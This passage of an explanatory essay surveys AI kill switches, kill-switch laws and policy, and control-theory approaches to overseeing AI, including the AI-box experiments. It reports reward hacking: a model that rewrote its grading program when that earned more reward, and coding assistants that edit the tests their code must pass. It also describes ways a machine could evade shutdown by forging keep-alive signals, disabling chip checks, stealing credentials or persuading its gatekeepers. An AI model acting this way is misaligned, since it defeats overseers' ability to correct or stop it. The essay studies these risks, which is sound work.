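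Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires that a person overseeing a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, can interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Requiring a safe state addresses the problem Soares and colleagues raised, that stopping every crane on a building site at once could endanger people. But the article applies to systems based on their use rather than their capability, so it was not written with a superintelligence in mind. The requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into products.

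In September 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that lawmakers might need to decide whether to make kill switches compulsory and let outsiders check that they work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in kurucu ortağından "acil kapatma düğmesinin" zorunlu hale gelebileceği mesajı*, adds that he said many companies, including Anthropic, already have ways to switch their systems off, and that he wanted a wider policy debate to settle the details.

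An outside check would fill a gap in the American bill. Inspectors could ask a company to shut down a large system on a quiet night and time how long it took. Anadolu Ajansı, however, describes a switch that a third party could use, which is a much bigger step than inspection. Letting outsiders operate the switch would help when a company refuses to act, but it would also give hackers and governments another way to stop a system that is doing no harm.

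### How the switch could work

A law could let companies choose the shutdown technology, but their choice determines which copies of a system they can stop. The simplest method is to cut the power or the network connection to the servers. Neither stops a copy running elsewhere, and cutting only the network leaves the servers running, though isolated.

A second approach is to withdraw an agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys it uses to get into other systems. Scribner describes a commercial product that does this, "Agent Kill Switch" from MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce. An operator can stop one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Withdrawing credentials can hamper an escaped copy wherever it runs, because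 the services it tries to use will deny it access. But the copy can keep computing, and it may steal credentials that nobody has cancelled.

The most ambitious idea is to build the switch into the chips. Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a keep-alive signal from the authorities, perhaps every minute, and stop if none came. A machine could evade an ordinary switch by blocking the order to stop, but blocking the keep-alive signal would shut it down. To keep running, the machine would have to forge the signal, disable the chips' check for it or persuade the authorities to keep sending it.

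The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed something similar in 2024, with chips that would need a valid operating licence to run. Scribner reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them.

Of these methods, only the chip mechanism could stop a stolen copy without anyone having to find it. If the authorities stopped renewing licences, every chip with the mechanism would stop, whoever owned it. This would also stop a great deal of harmless work, unless the authorities could tell which chips were running the copy. Chips without the mechanism, including those already sold, would keep running. CNAS therefore says that the countries with access to the most advanced chips would have to coordinate so that every such chip includes the mechanism. Even then, older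 chips might be enough to run an escaped system.

A keep-alive signal could also fail by accident. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each chip needs a message every minute, and one message in a million is lost. On average, one chip would stop needlessly every ten minutes. Designers could let each chip miss ten messages in a row before stopping. That would nearly eliminate stoppages from lost messages, but it would give a dangerous system ten more minutes to run. It would not help if the authority's own transmitter broke down for an hour, because every chip that relied on it would stop.

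### The switch that the government used in June

The US government has already shown that it can have a leading AI model switched off. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably identify its users' nationalities, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls the practical effect a global kill switch. Access was no obstacle because the models ran only on their maker's servers and the maker obeyed. The models also did not resist, so the case offers little evidence about shutting down a machine that would.

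The case also gives the best support for the objection that governments may abuse such a power. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models. The Secretary of Defense, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, celebrated the order.

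Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* asks who gets to use a kill switch and on what evidence. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process. The AI Kill Switch Act partly does this, with a list of incidents, a requirement that orders be proportionate, a report to Congress and a right of appeal. So the complaint in Charles (2026), *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, that the government could shut AI down "on a whim" is overstated.

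But the list of incidents is broad, including any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A programming assistant arguably does this when it edits the tests its code is supposed to pass, and such behaviour is common enough that a hostile official could probably find an example at any large company. The official would still have to defend a shutdown as proportionate, though perhaps only after the company had lost weeks of business. In October, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complained in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it remained dangerously unclear who would use these switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

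Shutting down a useful system also does harm. The Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) argues that the June order hurt people who were using the models to defend computer networks, angered Europeans and let Chinese competitors gain ground. The government lifted the order after several weeks. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that depend on a model when the government orders its maker to shut it down.

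A switch that can stop an important service is an obvious target for an attacker. The most extreme criticism is a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), whose title is an exaggeration as a general claim. The American bill requires the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. Backups would reduce that risk, but if a backup that takes over automatically runs the same dangerous model, the shutdown will achieve nothing.

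Companies also worry about competitors. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares a kill switch to the brakes that let cars go fast, and argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers. His argument may hold for the cost of building a switch, especially if a law makes every large rival build one too. It is less convincing about using the switch, because a shutdown helps competitors, as Vermeer pointed out.

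### Why Britain refused

Some members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems in the United Kingdom (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). On 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected a "last-resort power", saying that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). The government declined to create a switch because it considered AI too hard to switch off, which is almost the reverse of the unplug retort.

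The UK government gave lack of access as its reason for rejecting a kill switch. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays a BBC report that blocking a dangerous model inside Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere or developers abroad built another. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sympathised with the decision. *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, says that a single country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the companies that run the infrastructure.

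The argument is strong for a rogue system spread across many countries but weaker for one running in a British data centre, where a legal power to cut the electricity could save time even if it did nothing about copies abroad. The June order also shows that the argument depends on the country. The United States could stop two models worldwide with a letter because their developer was American. It could not do the same to a Chinese developer's model, or to one whose weights anyone can download.

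In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave another reason for caution about AI laws in general when he told the BBC that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models and was "not something any one country could pass" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). If companies can respond to a strict law by leaving, each country has a reason to wait for the others to act first.

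### An off switch for AI development

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) uses "off switch" more broadly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher argued that countries should build the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and deployment internationally. They call this an off switch and want it to lead to a coordinated halt. Clark had something similar in mind in June 2026, when he told the BBC that the AI industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal (MyJoyOnline). He wanted the option of slowing AI development, which a button that stops one finished product does not provide.

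MIRI's switch is meant for use before a superintelligence exists, so no superintelligence could interfere with it. Access and detection would also be easier in some respects, because governments would be looking for large stocks of advanced chips, which fill buildings and use a great deal of electricity, rather than a program hidden on a stranger's computer. Licensed chips of the kind CNAS proposed could help enforce a halt. Detection would become harder if researchers found ways to train dangerous systems with far less computing power.

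Deciding to halt development would be much harder, because governments would have to give up valuable technology based on a forecast, and each would need to trust that the others had stopped too. Stanciuc reports that Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, told the Associated Press in September that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment". If Congress passed a law about shutting down products after such a moment, the law could still be useful in the next one. An agreement to halt development would have to come before the disaster it was meant to prevent, so governments would have to act without such a moment unless a smaller disaster came first.

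## Is the control problem a problem in control engineering?

Control engineers have a mathematical theory of how to keep a machine doing what its operators want, and it explains why a working off switch can be useless. But the theory covers only part of Bostrom's control problem, because it usually assumes that the operators know what they want and can predict roughly how the machine will respond, and that the machine is not trying to outwit them. Several engineers have argued since 2025 that their methods could still help with AI. They have proved some useful results, mostly about simple properties of systems far weaker than a superintelligence.

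### How feedback works

Heating a room involves all the basic parts of a control system. The room is the controlled system, or plant. A thermometer is the sensor, and the furnace is the actuator, the part that acts on the room. The thermostat is the controller, which turns the furnace on and off. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, which summarises a textbook chapter, calls this loop of sensing, computing and acting the central concept in control. It is a feedback loop because the furnace changes the temperature, which then determines what the furnace does next.

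Suppose a heater keeps a room *h* degrees warmer than the air outside. If somebody fixes *h* at 10 when it is 10°C outside, the room settles at 20°C. When the temperature outside drops to 0°C, the room cools to 10°C. Now suppose a controller measures the room's temperature *T* and sets

*h* = 10 + 9 × (20 − *T*).

On the colder day, the room settles where *T* = 10 + 9 × (20 − *T*), which is 19°C. Feedback reduces a drop of ten degrees to one without a weather forecast. Engineers can remove the last degree with a correction that builds up until the error is zero.

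According to FBSwiki, feedback can also make a system unstable and feed a sensor's errors into it. Many people have caused a small instability in the shower by continuing to turn the tap during the few seconds the hot water takes to arrive.

To design a controller, engineers describe the system by its state, a list of numbers such as a car's position and speed. They then need to know whether they can steer the state and whether they can tell what it is. *Controllability and Observability*, a textbook chapter, defines a state as reachable if some input takes the system there from zero in a finite time. A system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer it from any state to any other. FBSwiki's summary of another chapter describes a system as observable if engineers can work out its state from its inputs and measured outputs over some period.

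### A danger that grows unseen

The following system is controllable but not observable:

*x*₁′ = −*x*₁ + *u*

*x*₂′ = 0.5*x*₂ + *u*

The prime means "rate of change", and *u* is the operator's input, which affects both variables. The system is safe when both are near zero. Without input, *x*₁ shrinks toward zero and *x*₂ grows. The operator's only instrument measures *x*₁.

The standard test for controllability compares the input's direct effects on the two variables, (1, 1), with its effects one step later, (−1, 0.5). These pairs are not multiples of each other, so the operator can steer *x*₁ and *x*₂ to any values. If the operator could see *x*₂, the rule *u* = −1.5*x*₂ would be enough. It changes the second equation to *x*₂′ = −*x*₂, so the danger would halve about every 0.7 time units, and *x*₁ would settle too.

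But the equation for *x*₁ does not contain *x*₂, so *x*₂ has no effect on the instrument's readings. With no input, *x*₂ doubles every ln 2 / 0.5 ≈ 1.4 time units while the reading falls towards zero.

A better controller would not help. If two copies of the system are identical except that *x*₂ starts at 0.01 in one and −0.01 in the other, their instruments show the same readings. A controller that relies on those readings therefore gives both copies the same input, so the gap between their values of *x*₂ doubles every 1.4 time units whatever the controller does. After 14 time units the gap is more than 20, and at least one copy is more than 10 away from safety.

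This is a mathematical version of Wiener's point that a working switch is useless to someone who cannot see the danger. OpenAI was in a similar position during the Hugging Face break-in.

In this example, the system would be observable if the instrument measured the sum *x*₁ + *x*₂. The operator could then work out both variables by following that one reading over time. People therefore don't have to record everything a machine does, provided that the danger affects something they do record and they know the equations well enough to recognise it. Some hidden variables are also harmless. If the 0.5 were −0.5, *x*₂ would die away on its own.

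Observability covers only part of Wiener's worry, because a system counts as observable even if working out its state takes too long to be useful. Suppose the operator sees *x*₂ only after a delay and corrects it in proportion to the latest reading. If the delay is 2 time units or more, no correction of this kind can keep *x*₂ under control, however strong it is. A better controller could predict what has happened since the reading, but only with accurate equations.

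In *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, Gopinath (2026) recalls a case in which people had control but could not tell what was happening. Test pilots disliked aircraft whose autopilot disconnected the joystick from the control surfaces, because they could no longer feel how the plane was behaving. Gopinath, whose doctoral work was on observers, the mathematical devices that estimate a system's state, proposed moving the joystick according to a running estimate of the aircraft's state and including a switch that gave control back to the pilot. He thinks AI alignment raises the same question of whether people can estimate enough of a system's state to know when to intervene.

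### Different problems called "control"

The phrase "control problem" is older than Bostrom's use of it. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, uses it for the part of Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns that dealt with keeping the gun pointed at its target. Readers interested in AI may now come across at least four technical meanings of "control".

| Use of "control" | The question | An example |
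|---|---|---|
| Control engineering | How can a controller keep a system close to a chosen state? | Holding a room at 20°C |
| Reinforcement learning | Which way of acting earns the most reward? | Learning to win at checkers |
| Bostrom's control problem | How can people keep a superintelligence from acting against their interests? | Giving it suitable goals before switching it on |
| "AI control", since 2023 | Which safeguards work even if a model is trying to get round them? | Checking a model's code before it runs |

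In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, the prediction problem is to work out how much reward a given way of acting will earn, and the control problem is to find the best way of acting. This control problem is almost the opposite of Bostrom's. A program that solved reinforcement learning's control problem perfectly would be an optimal agent of the kind Turner and colleagues studied, which avoids shutdown under most reward functions.

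"Controllability" also has two meanings. Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *Position*, use it for an AI system's ability to remain "reliably interruptible, overridable, redirectable, and constrainable" while it runs, which is close to corrigibility. In control engineering, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can steer it into any state, including harmful ones. A chatbot that anyone could talk into anything would be highly controllable in this sense but quite unsafe.

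A newcomer could easily take Bostrom's phrase for a problem in control engineering, but clear written examples of this mistake are hard to find. The mistake may be rare, or it may come up mostly in conversation. Some writers also use a longer name that makes the mistake less likely, as Conn (2015) did in *The Superintelligence Control Problem* when introducing an essay by the researcher Daniel Dewey.

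Confusion between meanings is better documented within AI safety. The LessWrong post *Separating the "control problem" from the "alignment problem"* opens with the writer admitting to often being confused about how "loss of control" differs from "misalignment". The post limits "control" to measures that don't change how the machine makes choices, such as monitoring and a kill switch, and concludes that control under that definition is probably useless against a superintelligence. This definition covers roughly what Bostrom called capability control, but his control problem also included motivation selection. A reader who missed the difference might think the post had declared Bostrom's problem hopeless.

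Elkus (2019), in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, deliberately connects control engineering with Bostrom's control problem. He calls people who worry about superintelligence "aspiring control theorists" because he sees them as followers of Wiener, Turing and Good. In Elkus's account, Wiener's version of the problem is that designers lose control of what they build. From the late 1960s, critics asked instead whose needs a technology serves. Elkus illustrates this with Jessica, a teenager whose old laptop is spying on her because security designers had armies and large organisations in mind.

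Elkus finds the political theorist Langdon Winner's version the darkest. Winner thought people could come to depend on a technology so completely that they lost control of it, even if no machine resisted them. Elkus gives the example of generals who buy computers to make their forces more flexible and end up commanding corporals by video link.

Elkus complains that believers in the superintelligence version of the control problem imagine an adversary that foresees every trap and can escape from any container, so by their own assumptions nothing could stop it. This is a fair criticism of stories in which the machine cannot lose, but it doesn't apply to the example above, in which *x*₂ foresees nothing and the operator still can't stop it.

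### What engineers can usually take for granted

A thermostat regulates a room to a temperature that somebody has chosen. Asaro likewise describes negative feedback as reducing the distance between a result and "a pre-specified goal". In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell describes a similar arrangement as the standard model of AI, in which "we define the objectives; and the machine does the rest". He has pointed out that control theory shares this assumption, because its engineers typically design a controller to minimise a cost function that somebody has already written down.

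Setting the objective causes little trouble for a room thermostat, but it is a large part of the problem for a superintelligence, and better feedback does not correct a bad objective. If somebody lights a fire next to the thermometer, a perfect thermostat will keep the thermometer at 20°C while the bedrooms freeze. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) acknowledges a similar difficulty with language models. What a person ultimately wants cannot be observed directly, so training uses a learned score instead, which the paper calls an imperfect sensor.

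Engineers also usually have a model of the plant. It can be rough, as the heating example shows, but they need some idea of how the system will respond and how wrong they might be. Amo Alonso and Pavone, who work in aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford, argue that engineers learned to run jet engines and chemical reactors safely without fully understanding them, by measuring a few important quantities and correcting those. This is a good answer to the claim that people must understand every part of an AI system before they can control it. But engineers knew which quantities mattered in a jet engine, and it is much less clear which ones we could use to tell that a superintelligence was becoming dangerous.

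The biggest difference is that a jet engine has no model of its controller. In Wiener's anti-aircraft problem, people controlled the gun, and only the enemy pilot might try to fool the gunner. In Bostrom's problem, the machine that people are trying to control might be the adversary. The variable *x*₂ is hidden because of where somebody put the instrument, but a machine that understood the instrument could choose to hide its actions by carrying them out where the instrument would not register them.

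Current AI systems can learn to exploit the way people measure them. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model earned rewards for solving programming tasks and could rewrite the program that graded its work. It tried this from the start and failed, so it went back to solving the tasks. It returned to cheating once cheating earned more reward than further improvement at the tasks. An engineer who inspected the model in the middle period would have seen no cheating. The sequence resembles Bostrom's treacherous turn.

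### The argument for using control theory anyway

*Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) argues that control theory should be central to alignment research. Perrier thinks much of that research consists of observations about particular models, which are hard to generalise or compare. He also thinks researchers pay too little attention to how safeguards affect one another. For example, badly chosen training data could defeat a well-designed output filter.

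To organise this work, he proposes an "Alignment Control Stack" of ten layers, running from physical hardware through training and behaviour to society. Each layer has its own measurements and means of control. Pulling the plug would belong near the bottom. The stack is a sensible way to keep track of safeguards, but listing where people could intervene does not show that intervening there would work.

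Perrier illustrates the mathematics with a toy model of training. The model's weights at step *t* form a list of numbers *w*<sub>t</sub>, and a safety score *y*<sub>t</sub> depends on them:

*w*<sub>t+1</sub> = *w*<sub>t</sub> − *u*<sub>t</sub> + *ξ*<sub>t</sub>

*y*<sub>t</sub> = *c*·*w*<sub>t</sub> + *v*<sub>t</sub>

Here *u*<sub>t</sub> is the engineers' correction, *ξ*<sub>t</sub> and *v*<sub>t</sub> are random noise, and *c* is a known list of how much each weight contributes to the score. Standard methods then give the best estimate of the weights from the noisy scores and the best correction to make.

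In a version with a single weight that the controller measures directly, noise might typically push the weight up or down by 1 at each step. Without feedback, the weight would typically drift about 10 from its starting point in 100 steps. If the controller removes half of the weight's deviation from its target at each step, the typical distance from the target settles at about 1.2, however long training lasts.

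The theorems behind this are correct, but the toy model assumes away most of what makes alignment hard. It treats safety as a known linear function of the model's weights, and a policymaker supplies the target score. One of the quantities it minimizes measures the distance to an ideal set of weights, but an engineer who knew those weights could load them directly. The usual method for estimating hidden weights is also difficult to use in practice because it tracks the uncertainty in every pair of them, which means about a billion billion numbers for a model with a billion weights.

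Perrier answers several such objections. He responds to the charge that AI is too complex by arguing that some branches of control theory were designed for uncertain systems, and that approximate models can still provide useful limits on risk. This is reasonable if someone can show how wrong the approximation might be. He also considers Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He replies that this affects every method based on optimisation, and that control theory has tools for coping with uncertainty and adversaries. That is true, but those tools don't determine what the objective should be.

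Perrier's most relevant suggestion is to use the theory of dynamic games, in which each player picks the best strategy given what the other will do. He applies it to two AI systems that affect each other, and suggests using it for an AI system and its human overseers too. Control theory can therefore also cover systems that resist control. But solving such a game requires knowing each player's goals and possible actions, and people may know neither for a superintelligence.

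Millidge (2025), in *Maintaining Alignment During RSI As A Feedback Control Problem*, argues instead that good initial training will not be enough for a system that keeps changing through recursive self-improvement (RSI), so people will have to keep adjusting it. This is plausible, and being able to keep adjusting the system would be better than having Bostrom's single chance to set its goals properly. But it depends on corrigibility, because the machine must keep accepting adjustments as it grows more capable. Millidge presents the proposal as a high-level argument, not a finished method.

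### What engineers have proved about AI systems

Some of the most convincing guarantees come from safety filters, which check a command before a machine carries it out. Suppose a car is *h* metres from a wall, and a filter never lets it approach faster than 0.5*h* metres a second. It can do 5 metres a second from 10 metres away, but only 1 metre a second from 2 metres away. The distance can keep shrinking but never reaches zero, whatever the driver wants. Engineers call *h* a control barrier function.

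*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models that help run physical equipment, describes filters of this kind that can override or adjust a model's commands. The filters matter because language models lack formal guarantees that older control methods provide. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) reports that researchers have also applied the idea to text, using a filter that intervenes as a model chooses its next words.

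A filter of this kind is attractive because it doesn't depend on the machine's motives. It works if engineers can measure the danger, know how the equipment responds and keep the machine from bypassing the filter. A car's distance from a wall is easy to measure, but nobody knows how to write a formula for how close a superintelligence is to acting against human interests. A capable machine might also disable the filter, so the filter, like the plug, works only if the machine doesn't interfere with it.

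Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a controller that works inside a language model. As text passes through the model, each layer turns one long list of numbers into another. The controller's sensor is a weighted sum of these numbers that estimates some feature, such as how negative the text is. If the estimate is within a permitted range, the controller does nothing. Otherwise it makes the smallest change to the numbers that brings the estimate back to the edge of the range.

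For example, suppose there are only two numbers, with weights of 3 and 4, and the estimate is 10 when the limit is 5. The controller divides the excess of 5 by 3² + 4² = 25 and multiplies the result by each weight, so it subtracts 0.6 from the first number and 0.8 from the second. This lowers the estimate by 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, which brings it to the limit. In a test on the language model Llama-3-8B, such a controller made the text less negative while keeping it about as natural as before. In a simulator, another controller slowed a robot's movements without lowering its success rate.

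The mathematical guarantee applies to the sensor's estimate of the feature, not to the feature itself. Engineers set the sensor's weights using examples that people have labelled. This is easy for negative text, but there are no labelled examples of a superintelligence preparing a treacherous turn.

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, asked whether people can steer a model to a given result by talking to it. They treated a conversation as a control system, in which the user's prompts are the inputs and some measurable property of the reply is the output. They proved how many sample conversations are enough to find out which results are reachable. If there are *N* possible results, the number of samples *m* has to satisfy

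*m* ≥ max(*N*, ln(*δ*/*N*) / ln(1 − *p*)).

With that many samples, the chance of missing any result that occurs with probability *p* or more is at most *δ*. For ten possible results, *p* = 5% and *δ* = 5%, the formula gives 104 conversations. The proof doesn't require knowing how the model works, which helps with systems that nobody fully understands.

The same formula shows how hard it is to rule out rare disasters. With two possible results, safe and unsafe, testers would need about 3.7 million conversations to be 95% sure of seeing an unsafe result that occurs once in a million. The guarantee also applies only to the kind of conversation they sampled, as Cheng and colleagues state, so it would not rule out a treacherous turn.

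Cheng and colleagues asked three small language models to write stories with a given level of formality, from 0 to 1. After each attempt, the user told the model how formal the story had been and how formal it should have been. None of the models was fully controllable within five turns unless the first request included examples. With five examples, two were. The models often overshot, becoming much too formal after being told they had been too informal. Larger models did better, but even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for choosing at random.

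Cheng and colleagues call controllability "fragile", which fairly describes these results. The error rates may not apply to today's leading systems, which are much larger than the models tested. The tested models also appeared to be trying to comply, so the experiment does not measure how hard it would be to steer a model that was not.

Gopinath's paper has the most thoroughly checked mathematics, though it concerns designs on paper and not trained models. He sets two limits on a system's behaviour:

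*L*<sub>min</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>system</sub> ⊆ *L*<sub>max</sub>.

The system must be able to do everything in *L*<sub>min</sub>, the behaviour people require, and must do nothing outside *L*<sub>max</sub>, the behaviour they permit. An unplugged machine does nothing forbidden, but it also does nothing useful, so it fails the first requirement. Gopinath's main theorem covers systems with many parts, such as a team of AI agents with supervisors. If each part keeps to its own rules and each supervisor properly checks the parts below it, the whole system stays within its overall specification. Lean, a proof-checking program, has verified the formal version.

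Gopinath only proposes the next step, which is to have many copies of Lean check an AI system's actions while it runs. Someone would still have to prove that the software and its effects on the world match the mathematical model. He also leaves the choice of limits to people and institutions, so the theorem does not determine what a superintelligence should be allowed to do.

Amo Alonso and Pavone say that their own framework is "far from being a finished theory". They compare a person overseeing an AI agent to a controller that can see what the agent does but not what happens inside it, and can respond only with new instructions. They offer this as a formal model of the "brake pedal" that people such as Clark have called for. But they think such a brake should be the last line of defence, because a person can react only after the agent has acted.

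## Did the words "control", "box" and "containment" invite the misreadings?

The words probably made the unplug retort a little more tempting, but people were already making it decades before anyone wrote about AI in boxes. The words more clearly led people to think that the control problem belongs to control engineering, a mistake that someone who met the subject as "alignment" could not easily make. That mistake seems to be much rarer than the unplug retort.

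### A machine in a box

In everyday English, people contain a spill and put a dangerous animal in a box. Both words suggest one thing in one place, with people safely outside. If the thing is a computer, it presumably has a cable, and pulling it out is the obvious response to any trouble. The unplug retort is right about this computer in the locked room. But a reader who hears of "boxing" an AI has little reason to imagine a service that runs in a dozen data centres and has customers in every hospital.

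The image of a captive machine is older than Bostrom's book. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes "AI boxing" as keeping a machine in a "leak-proof" environment, such as special hardware or a simulated world. It traces a well-known objection to boxing to the writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 imagined a machine that thinks millions of times faster than its guards and could easily give them "helpful advice" that would also set it free.

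In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky tested whether a human guard could keep the box shut. He explains the dispute behind the test as a conversation between two people. One proposes sealing an AI in hardware that can communicate only with its programmers. The other answers that an AI smarter than people would talk the programmers into releasing it. The first person can't imagine this, because he thinks he can always say no.

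Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. They had to talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay the gatekeeper if the gatekeeper did not let him out. He played against Nathan Russell in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), a message to a mailing list, that both gatekeepers let him out, though the second conversation took about four hours. In another message, he refused to publish the conversations because he did not want people to read them and decide they would not have been convinced.

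Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence". Someone who succeeded only one time in three would still win twice in a row about 11% of the time. The gatekeepers also knew that no real machine would escape, so giving in would cost them only $10 or $20. Still, an ordinary human persuaded them by typing, which makes it less comfortable to rely on "I can always just say no" against a superintelligence.

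Yudkowsky's rules for later tests say that a gatekeeper may not arrange to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as the AI argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. The rule is sensible because the test is about persuasion, and a gatekeeper could otherwise win by refusing to take part. But anyone who hears only that a machine in a box is talking to a single gatekeeper will naturally ask why the gatekeeper doesn't pull the plug. A machine able to talk the gatekeeper into opening the box could probably also talk the gatekeeper out of cutting the power.

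Two 2012 papers brought this vocabulary into academic journals. "Thinking Inside the Box", by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, examined an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous. In the other paper, Yampolskiy wrote about the "confinement problem", a term he took from computer security, where it means stopping a program from leaking the information it handles. Readers outside that field are more likely to think of a prison cell than of the hidden communication channels that security engineers have in mind.

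### "Superintelligence cannot be contained"

The word "containment" reached a much wider public in January 2021 through a theorem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that perfect containment is impossible because of the halting problem, a limit that Turing discovered in the 1930s. He proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever.

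The containment proof shows that no checker can tell, for every program, whether running it would harm people. If one existed, we could take any harmless program *T* and write a new program that runs *T* and then does something harmful. The new program would harm people exactly when *T* finishes, so the checker's output for it would reveal whether *T* finishes. The checker would then solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

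Alfonseca and colleagues published the journal version in January 2021, and the headlines went further than the theorem. The Max Planck Society titled its press release *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. Technology Decisions ran *Can we control super-intelligent AI? Scientists think not* (2021), and Process Online published *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable* (2021) six days later. Alfonseca was more careful, telling the technology news site Synced (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all".

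The theorem rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. Engineers might still be able to establish that a particular machine is safe, just as anyone can see that a program which adds two numbers will finish, even though no general method can tell whether every program will. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply and answered that safety proofs work only for restricted kinds of program, and that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty could not be so restricted. That is a reasonable worry about how hard the proof would be, but it is a weaker claim than saying the proof is impossible.

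The theorem also doesn't refute the unplug retort. In the paper, a machine counts as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it run otherwise. Unplugging every suspicious machine prevents the harm but also stops harmless machines, and the theorem doesn't rule that out. A reader who answered the headlines with "then unplug it" would have had a fair point, though the four conditions would still have to hold.

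The paper is also good evidence that the vocabulary can mislead, because it uses "control problem" in two ways. It first uses the term in Bostrom's broad sense, for the problem people face in getting a superintelligence to act in their interests. Later it uses the same term for a short procedure that disables a program if the checker finds it harmful and otherwise lets it run, so in this second sense the control problem is about when to use an off switch.

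Some writers on AI safety have deliberately narrowed the word "control" in the same way. *Separating the “control problem” from the “alignment problem”* gives the example of a dangerous machine whose makers have installed a monitor and a kill switch, and suggests that people in that situation "should probably just flip the kill-switch". Someone who learned the word from such examples could understandably think that the control problem had an easy solution.

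### What the writers meant

Bostrom did not expect a box to hold a superintelligence for long. He wrote in *Superintelligence* that capability control is "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure", and that people would have to master motivation selection unless they meant to keep the machine confined forever. The reading guide *Superintelligence 20* summarises the passage the same way.

Bostrom's pages on boxing are mostly about how boxes fail. In one example, a machine with no arms and no network connection might still send radio signals by shuffling the electrons in its own circuits. Engineers could stop this with a metal mesh, but he asked how many similar weaknesses nobody had thought of. He also warned that physical confinement could give people a false sense of security unless they treated it as "icing on the cake". People who knew only the chapter's vocabulary might think he planned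 to lock the machine up, though readers of the whole chapter would be unlikely to.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes making machines uncertain about what people want. In Bostrom's terms this is motivation selection, which is quite different from a box, but Russell kept the word "control".

Other people who worried about superintelligence disliked the word "control". Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry in an online reference work on the subject, says "control problem" can sound adversarial, as if a rocket were already heading the wrong way and somebody had to force it back on course. "Alignment" was meant to suggest pointing the rocket the right way from the start. The entry also objects to "AI safety" because the term makes safety sound like an extra. Engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety, since staying up is part of what a bridge has to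 do.

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* says that if a machine has an off switch, its designers should first ask how to make the machine want the switch to exist, rather than how to protect the switch with armed guards. Cutting the machine off from the Internet may still be wise, but only as a fallback. The entry compares this to the concrete shell around a nuclear reactor, which engineers build in case the core melts down, though operators still try to prevent a meltdown.

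These writers feared that the word "control" would lead researchers to design a machine that wants to escape and then try to hold it. This complaint differs from the one about the plug, but the two are related. Anyone who pictures the machine as a prisoner will think first of stronger bars or a quick way to subdue it, and the quick way to subdue a computer is to cut the power.

### The retort is older than the boxes

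The unplug retort is older than this vocabulary, so the vocabulary can't have caused it. Turing mentioned turning off the power in 1951, and by 1960 Wiener was answering people who relied on human interference. The AI-box experiments came more than forty years after Wiener's answer.

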